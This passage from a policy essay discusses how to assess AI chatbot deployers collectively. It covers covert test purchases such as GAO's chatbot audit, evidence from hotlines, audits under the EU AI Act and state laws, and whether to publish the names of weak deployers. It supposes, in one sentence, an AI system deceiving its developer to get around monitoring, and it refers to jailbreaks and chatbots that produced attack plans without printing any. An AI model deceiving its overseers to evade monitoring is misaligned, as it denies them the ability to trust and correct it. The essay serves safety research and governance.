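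The testers should also run an extra round after certain events, such as the release of a capable open-weight model or the publication of a new jailbreak. They can anticipate some of these events. According to Bengio and colleagues, open-weight models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If only three well-protected products can write a convincing scam today, the testers should expect a downloadable model to be able to write one within about a year. The group may then fail the test even if none of the three products has changed.

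### Could other evidence replace test purchases?

A test purchase shows what someone could get, but not how many people try or what they do with the answer. Two other sources could fill some of these gaps.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Test purchases | What a specified user could get, even before anyone is hurt | How often real users try |
| Pooled incidents and bans | Attempts that deployers noticed | Undetected users and models that people run themselves |
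| Traces of actual harm | Which tools offenders really used | Harms that leave no trace, or none until it is too late |

Pooled records would be hard to compare at present. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers vary widely in how much they reveal about their safeguards and monitoring. The records may be most useful for designing better tests. *Position* says that a red team's prompts may not resemble what offenders write, and recommends that companies share real examples through programmes with trusted organisations. Testers of the scam could similarly learn from shared records how fraudsters phrase their requests and where they go after a ban.

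Traces of harm come closest to what an assessor ultimately wants to know. Hotlines that receive reports of child abuse images can legally hold such images, so they could do the tracing that *Position* suggests. They could draw a random sample of newly reported AI-made images, look for watermarks or hidden data that identify the generator, and count the images from each one.

Investigators' existing findings show why this would be useful. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making this material. Someone who tested only the best-known commercial image generators might have rated the group well without examining the main source of the abuse.

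The counts are easy to misread, though, because offenders remove identifying data, and with some open models they can remove the watermark by editing the code that produces the image. Suppose a hotline examines 1,000 images and traces 100 to a company that marks everything it makes, while the other 900 have no mark. The company looks like the worst source because it was the only one the hotline could identify. Offenders can also forge a watermark to blame someone else.

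Even the totals depend on who reports what. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American hotline, received more than 440,000 reports of AI-generated material related to child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2025, compared with 7,000 in 2023 and 2024, according to *Position*. That is more than sixty times as many, whereas the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, saw a fivefold increase since 2024. Abuse has very probably grown, but such different growth rates suggest that some of the American increase comes from companies looking harder or reporting more.

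The sources are most informative when their results conflict. If test purchases find fewer weak deployers each year while hotlines receive more AI-made images, offenders have probably moved to tools that aren't on the testers' list. Ziosi and colleagues describe systematically combining such evidence into one risk estimate as an unsolved problem. Until someone solves it, an assessor can publish the three results side by side.

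### Cost, gaming, misuse of the results and false precision

If testing each of 60 deployers takes the 12 hours that GAO's investigators allowed themselves, one person would need 720 hours, or 18 working weeks, before any expert checks the answers. Testing all 200 would take more than a year. The testers can save time by letting software hold the first conversations and using people only where a deployer gives partial or inconsistent answers. They can also test a shared model or filter once in depth, then check briefly that each deployer uses it. These shortcuts will miss some weaknesses that a person would have found, so the testers should also spend the full 12 hours on a few deployers that did well in the automated round.

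Deployers could try to recognise the test and behave better while it lasts. Testers can make this harder by paying with ordinary cards, varying their wording and spreading the tests over many weeks, and they should retire any task that becomes public. They could also measure how much deployers change their behaviour by repeating some of the tasks under their own name. If a chatbot refuses a task from the named tester but helps when the tester is anonymous, its results in announced tests are a poor guide to its usual behaviour.

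A more awkward objection is that the results would help criminals. *Position* names 14 widely used image and video generators and reports that only OpenAI's two Sora models have public documentation with a section on child sexual abuse material, while five have no such documentation at all. (A generator may have safeguards that its maker hasn't described.) The paper also warns that such openness helps careful users find protected models and helps offenders find vulnerable ones. The testers can reduce the danger by publishing the totals immediately and giving each deployer only its own results, with time to fix the problem before anyone publishes names. The delay achieves less for a downloadable model, because nobody can repair the copies that people already have. The testers should keep any ranking of such models by their usefulness to fraudsters private, because it would still save a beginner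 some searching.

Finally, critics could say that a figure such as 4.9% looks far more exact than it is. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially in comparisons between different kinds of harm. The calculation accounts for random sampling error, but not for an incomplete list, an unrealistic task, a red team less inventive than real fraudsters, or a recent change to a filter.

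The testers should therefore report each harm separately and state what each figure assumes. In the example, they could say that probably fewer than 5% of the listed deployers are weak, but that the share of all deployers could be as high as 36% if all the missing ones are weak. The testers can use this range to decide how to spend the next month's budget. Testing the other 140 listed deployers and finding no failures would lower the 36% only to 33%, so they would do better to look for the missing 100.

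## Who could run such a test and act on the result?

The test purchases need only ordinary accounts, some money and a few experts to grade the answers, so many organisations could run them. Far fewer could obtain the companies' usage figures, and hardly any could make a weak deployer change its product. The organisation that runs the test therefore doesn't have to be the one that acts on the result.

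### Six candidates

| Assessor | What it can see | Who might influence it | What it can order | Reach over small and foreign deployers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing institute | Products, and some models before release | Companies whose cooperation it needs | Usually nothing | Any product it can buy or download |
| Legislative auditor | Products, as a customer | Politicians who request its work | Nothing from companies | Any product it can buy or download |
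| The EU's AI Office | Products, plus information it can demand | EU institutions and member states | Changes to general-purpose models, and fines | Foreign companies that serve the EU, if it can find them |
| Private auditor | A client's internal records | The client that pays | Nothing | Only companies that hire it |
| Industry body | Whatever members share | Its members | At most, a member's departure | Only members |
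| Outside researchers | Products, as a customer | Their funders | Nothing | Any product they can buy or download |

GAO's covert test of four chatbots was unusual for a legislative auditor, since such auditors typically review government functions, as FedScoop notes. But GAO has long run covert tests on federal agencies. *Investigative Operations*, testimony from 2007, describes how investigators used counterfeit documents to carry radioactive material of the kind used in dirty bombs across the northern and southern US borders. After such an operation, GAO tells the agency what happened and suggests remedies if necessary. An agency that ignores the advice may have to explain itself to Congress, which funds it, but an AI company can ignore GAO without breaking any law.

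GAO is also slow. Its audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, according to AP, although no chatbot took more than 12 hours to produce an attack plan. Much of the remaining time presumably went to preparation, checking the plans and collecting the companies' replies. GAO did the work because one senator asked for it, so an annual test would need a standing instruction from Congress, like the one requiring states to inspect tobacco shops.

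A government institute such as the UK's AISI has more technical skill, and companies voluntarily let it examine some models before release. To keep that access, the institute has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it would be testing in secret. It could reduce this conflict of interest by giving the secret testing to a separate team.

An industry body would have trouble judging its own members, and the weakest deployers probably wouldn't join. The DNA synthesis consortium is a discouraging precedent. When 13 of its members were tested, 12 shipped influenza DNA.

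Outside researchers can choose their targets, but companies can close the researchers' accounts for breaking the terms of use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends legal "safe harbors" for researchers and auditors who test in good faith and follow good practice.

The best arrangement may be for a public body to pay an outside team for the covert tests and pass the detailed results to a regulator. The team wouldn't depend on any company's goodwill, and the regulator could demand the usage figures that customers can't see. But most of the relevant laws currently require regulators to check companies one at a time.

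### The EU's AI Act

The Act reaches further than the American laws. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the Act covers companies that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers systems whose output people use in the EU, so a chatbot company can't avoid the Act just by having no European office.

The Act's duties on "systemic risk" fall on individual companies, although the term suggests a judgement about the whole market. A company that provides a general-purpose model posing such a risk must identify and reduce the risk from that model, and a voluntary code of practice explains how. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act itself contains relatively little on malicious misuse, while the code calls for extensive measures against it.

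Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either to check compliance or to investigate systemic risks in the EU. The office could carry out part of a group test by giving several companies' models the same tasks and comparing the results.

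The rest would be harder, because the AI Office shares enforcement with national authorities. A user who leaves a large developer's chatbot for a small website may also move from the AI Office's jurisdiction to a national authority's. Each authority could then find that the company it supervises had complied, and neither would be responsible for what the user obtained by moving between the two companies. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that governments have the money and expertise to supervise AI agents, which is a reason to doubt they could test hundreds of deployers.

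### Three states, one template

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the third American state, after California and New York, to adopt a safety law for the most powerful AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as versions of the same template. Illinois' version applies to "frontier developers", which train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), this probably covers only a handful of companies today.

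A company that only hosts or resells another's model isn't a frontier developer, however many people use its service. The laws may still protect most users, because large developers may well apply the same safeguards nationwide. Lawmakers estimate that the three states represent about 40% of the American AI market, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). But this would make little difference to someone looking for the least protected deployer.

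The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does anticipate one argument about competitors. It excludes information from its definition of catastrophic risk if the public can already get it in substantially similar form, but only from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't defend a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same one. This is close to a pre-AI baseline, and it avoids the problem of two equally dangerous models excusing each other. (The Act doesn't explain what happens if someone copies the rival's answer onto a public website.)

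The definition also requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Neither of GAO's scenarios seems to qualify. An ordinary explosive isn't one of the listed weapons, and a person who follows a chatbot's plan to attack a substation is directing the crime himself. The investment fraud from the earlier example of a group test would also fall outside the definition, since a person runs it and the losses would probably be well below $1 billion.

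From 2029 the state's emergency management agency must publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about serious AI incidents. This report is the closest the Act comes to assessing deployers as a group. It will count incidents that developers or members of the public report, so it will miss most of what happens on small websites. But the agency may add any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, which could include the results of someone else's covert test.

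*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) puts the maximum penalty for a large developer at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company that just reaches the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The paper also describes Illinois as the only one of the three states to require an independent audit, though WTOP News reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough. The Trump administration strongly opposes such state laws, so their future is uncertain.

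As signed in 2024, Colorado's AI Act binds deployers as well as developers when AI helps to decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at school, according to National Law Review. Including deployers brings in far more organisations, but the duty still concerns how each employer treats applicants. If every employer's system rejects the same applicant, a shared failure could be to blame even if each employer has met its duty.

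### What would a private audit leave out?

From 2028, each large developer covered by the Illinois Act must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the findings.

TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", WTOP News reports. The Act limits this problem by having auditors mainly check whether the developer has met the Act's requirements, which include publishing a safety framework and following it. But the Act sets no limit on the remaining risk, so a company that faithfully follows a weak framework could get a clean report.

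California is preparing auditors before requiring audits. SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" by 2028. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to hire one to offer AI in the state. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the senator who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. CIO Dive reports that a second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

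SB 813 could help with a group test because it requires the agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies, to help identify standards. Those engineers could agree on the same tasks and number of attempts, which would make different companies' results comparable. But the law doesn't require them to attempt this, and they might prefer tasks on which their own products do well.

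Brundage and colleagues propose a more demanding audit than either state requires. It would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the company's public products, its internal use of AI, and how it makes decisions. The audit could provide one of four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out significant deception. They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies, because the other two aren't yet feasible.

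The proposal addresses the weaknesses of paid auditors. It would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, make people wait before moving between auditing and industry, and require auditors to disclose financial relationships. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

Such an audit still examines only one company. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", such as testing one component in isolation and drawing conclusions about the whole organisation. Examining each organisation in isolation and drawing conclusions about the market would be the same error. An auditor with full access to a company's logs might see that a user gave up after twelve refusals, but not that he got his answer from a different website that evening.

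The proposal defines frontier AI as any system no more than a year behind the best. Bengio and colleagues report that open-weight models are less than a year behind. If that's right, the definition includes the developers of the best open-weight models, but not everyone who hosts them. In *Position*, Goemans and colleagues suggest supervising cloud deployment as well as models, which would reach some of those hosts, but not someone with a powerful computer at home.

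Auditors could take one step towards a group assessment without new powers. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions stop being true. Auditors who conclude that a filter keeps certain dangerous help away from novices could state in their report that this assumes no other deployer offers the same help without a filter. The report would then lapse once another deployer released such a product, even if the audited company had changed nothing.

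### What can companies tell one another?

AI companies already exchange some information about threats. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. OpenAI also publishes reports on groups it has banned, including the one behind the Takaichi campaign. These reports can help another company recognise a method, but they are less useful for recognising a person, who can open a new account under a different name.

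A pooled record of banned users, like the opioid clearinghouse for drug orders, would be more useful for that purpose but much harder to set up lawfully. Companies can exchange a jailbreak fairly easily because it needn't contain personal data, but names, email addresses and conversations are harder to share. In the EU, a company needs a legal basis for passing on personal data, and people can ask to see and correct the data it holds about them.

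Competition law matters most when companies act together. If ten rivals agree to turn away the same customers, a court might treat this as an illegal boycott. Sharing the reason for a ban and letting each company decide independently would be safer, but a company could then ignore the warning.

Trade-secret protection can keep information from spreading even after a company has reported it. Under the Illinois Act, a developer must report a serious incident to the state within 72 hours. After considering the risks to trade secrets and security, the state can pass the report to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but the list doesn't include other developers. If one company discovered an AI system deceiving it to get around monitoring, a competitor with a similar system might hear nothing from Illinois until the anonymised annual report.

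An agency could send a short technical warning to every developer without saying who reported the problem, so that all the companies could react before the next system makes an attempt. A covert test could also measure whether warnings about users reach other companies. The testers would deliberately get one account banned, then apply for accounts at other companies with the same name and payment card.

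Sharing bans would increase the harm from mistakes. Suppose a harmless person has accounts with ten companies, and each company has a one in a thousand chance of banning him by mistake. If every company copies every ban, he has about a 1% chance of losing all ten accounts. If companies act on a shared warning only after two of them have banned him independently, the chance falls to about one in 22,000. The second rule would protect more innocent people, but it would also let a fraudster keep nine accounts after his first ban. Both figures assume that the companies make mistakes independently, which may not be true, since a security researcher who triggers one company's filter may trigger several.

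### Should the assessor name the weak deployers?

GAO kept its techniques and the individual chatbots' results secret because, according to IBTimes UK, disclosure could help others repeat the tests. CCDH and CNN published the results for each of the ten chatbots they tested.

Naming companies gives them a reason to improve and helps parents, schools and employers choose a product. After the CCDH and CNN results, Meta and Microsoft announced changes. But the four companies in GAO's test also reported improvements, even though GAO hadn't published individual results. They may have acted because every reader knew that all four had failed. If only one had failed, anonymity would have protected it and put the other three under suspicion.

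How much anonymity slows down an attacker depends on how many deployers are weak and how long it takes to try one. If $K$ of $N$ deployers are weak and he tries them in random order, he reaches the first weak one after an average of

$$\frac{N+1}{K+1}$$

tries. In GAO's test, at least two of the four chatbots gave in for each kind of attack. An attacker choosing at random would need at most 1.7 tries on average, compared with one if GAO had named them. Keeping the names secret therefore protected very little. Keeping the prompts and techniques secret was probably worth much more, because he would otherwise have saved hours with each chatbot.

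If two of 60 deployers are weak, someone looking for one without knowing their names needs about 20 tries on average. At ten minutes per try, anonymity adds a little over three hours to the search. If it takes 12 hours to find out whether a deployer will give in, anonymity adds more than 200 hours, which may be enough to make the person stop. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest when weak deployers are rare and hard to recognise.

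Whether to publish names also depends on the kind of harm. A distressed teenager mostly uses the chatbot he already has, so a published ranking is unlikely to send him to a worse one and might lead his parents to a better one. By this reasoning, CCDH and CNN were right to publish names, especially since eight of the ten chatbots they tested usually helped, and anyone looking for a careless one would have found it almost immediately. When the test is about help with biological weapons, an assessor should usually publish only the totals.

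An assessor could still give the names privately to those who can do something about a weak deployer, such as the company that supplies its model, its cloud host, the app store that lists it or the regulator. The assessor needs to run enough trials to be sure it is naming the right deployer, and GAO's single attempt with each chatbot wouldn't be enough.

### Who has to act if every company complied?

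Suppose ten deployers have all met their legal duties, and a test shows that a novice can still get dangerous help by combining services from two of them. A regulator would have nobody to fine, and most proposed remedies would not change that. After the GAO test, Senator Hassan called for stronger safeguards before release, regular updates, and reports of illegal activity to the police. These duties are reasonable, but they too apply to each company separately.

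#### The weakest company

A regulator could order the least protected deployer to improve, which is often the cheapest way to make things harder for someone who shops around among deployers. But some deployer will always be the weakest, so the duty to improve needs a fixed minimum standard. Without one, the duty would pass from one company to the next forever. The standard would resemble Varian's negligence rule.

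The hardest question is whether to exempt small companies. Anthropic wants third parties to judge developers' safety arguments, but would spare smaller developers unnecessary work. That makes sense if a small company's model is weak, but much less sense if it is strong, because the company's size doesn't limit what an attacker can do with the model. An exemption should therefore depend on what users can do with the product rather than on the company's revenue.

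A minimum standard also does nothing about harm that adds up across companies. If ten companies each cause 70 injuries a week, they cause 700 in total, but there may be no weak company to correct.

#### The upstream supplier

A company that supplies many deployers can protect all their users with one change. In the earlier example of 60 sampled deployers, 40 relied on one host's filter, so one order to that host would have affected all 40. A developer could also require its customers to keep certain safeguards and stop supplying those that remove them.

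This works only while the deployer still depends on the supplier, so for an open-weight model any duty has to apply before release. Responsibility also tends to get lost along the supply chain. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands" problem, and argue that requiring providers to disclose information to the next company doesn't solve it. A supplier may not know what a customer has built, and the customer may not know which safeguards the supplier has changed.

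When a combination of models is unsafe, it is unclear which supplier should act. The company whose model did the harmless-looking part might have to refuse many innocent requests to prevent the combined use, so the other company should probably act first if it can still change its model.

#### Everyone together

A regulator could instead fine the whole group when it fails the test. Ten companies that expected to share a fine would have a reason to warn one another and to complain about a careless competitor.

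If a regulator fined the companies as a group, each would pay only part of the fine for its own carelessness. Suppose the fine is $100 million and ten companies split it equally. A safeguard that reduces the chance of failure by one percentage point saves the group $1 million on average, but saves the company that installs it only $100,000. If the safeguard costs $500,000, the company has no financial reason to install it. The regulator could restore the incentive by charging each company the full $100 million, but that would ruin a small company for a competitor's failure. Either kind of fine would also give companies a reason to hide evidence of a failure.

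Illinois can already charge its large developers a share of the cost of administering its Act. A law could extend such a fee to pay for an annual group test. This would be easier to justify than a fine because a fee doesn't imply that any of the companies did something wrong.

Insurance would also spread the cost, and it would give insurers a financial reason, which no single AI company has, to find out what their customers have in common. An insurer that covers ten AI companies could receive ten claims at once if they all relied on the same faulty filter. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments decide which AI risks insurers may exclude, and require explicit cover when they buy from frontier AI companies. But an insurer pays only if someone can show that an insured company was liable, and the anonymous host of an altered model is unlikely to buy a policy.

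#### The state

The state can act on deployers that no other candidate can reach. It can change the minimum standard, block a foreign website, prosecute its operator or negotiate with the government of the country where the operator lives. It can also reduce the harm without changing any AI product, for example by requiring DNA companies to screen orders or by protecting substations. Goemans and colleagues treat such resilience measures as a necessary addition to rules for AI companies.

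Governments already accept this role elsewhere. FATF judges countries on money laundering, and the Synar programme judges US states on tobacco sales. In both cases a higher body set the standard and could embarrass or penalise a government that missed it. No such body exists for AI, so a national government would have to set its own standard, test against it and publish any failure, which is a lot to ask when it would also take the blame. That is a good reason to give the testing to a body that answers to the legislature, and to require the government to reply to that body's findings by a fixed date.
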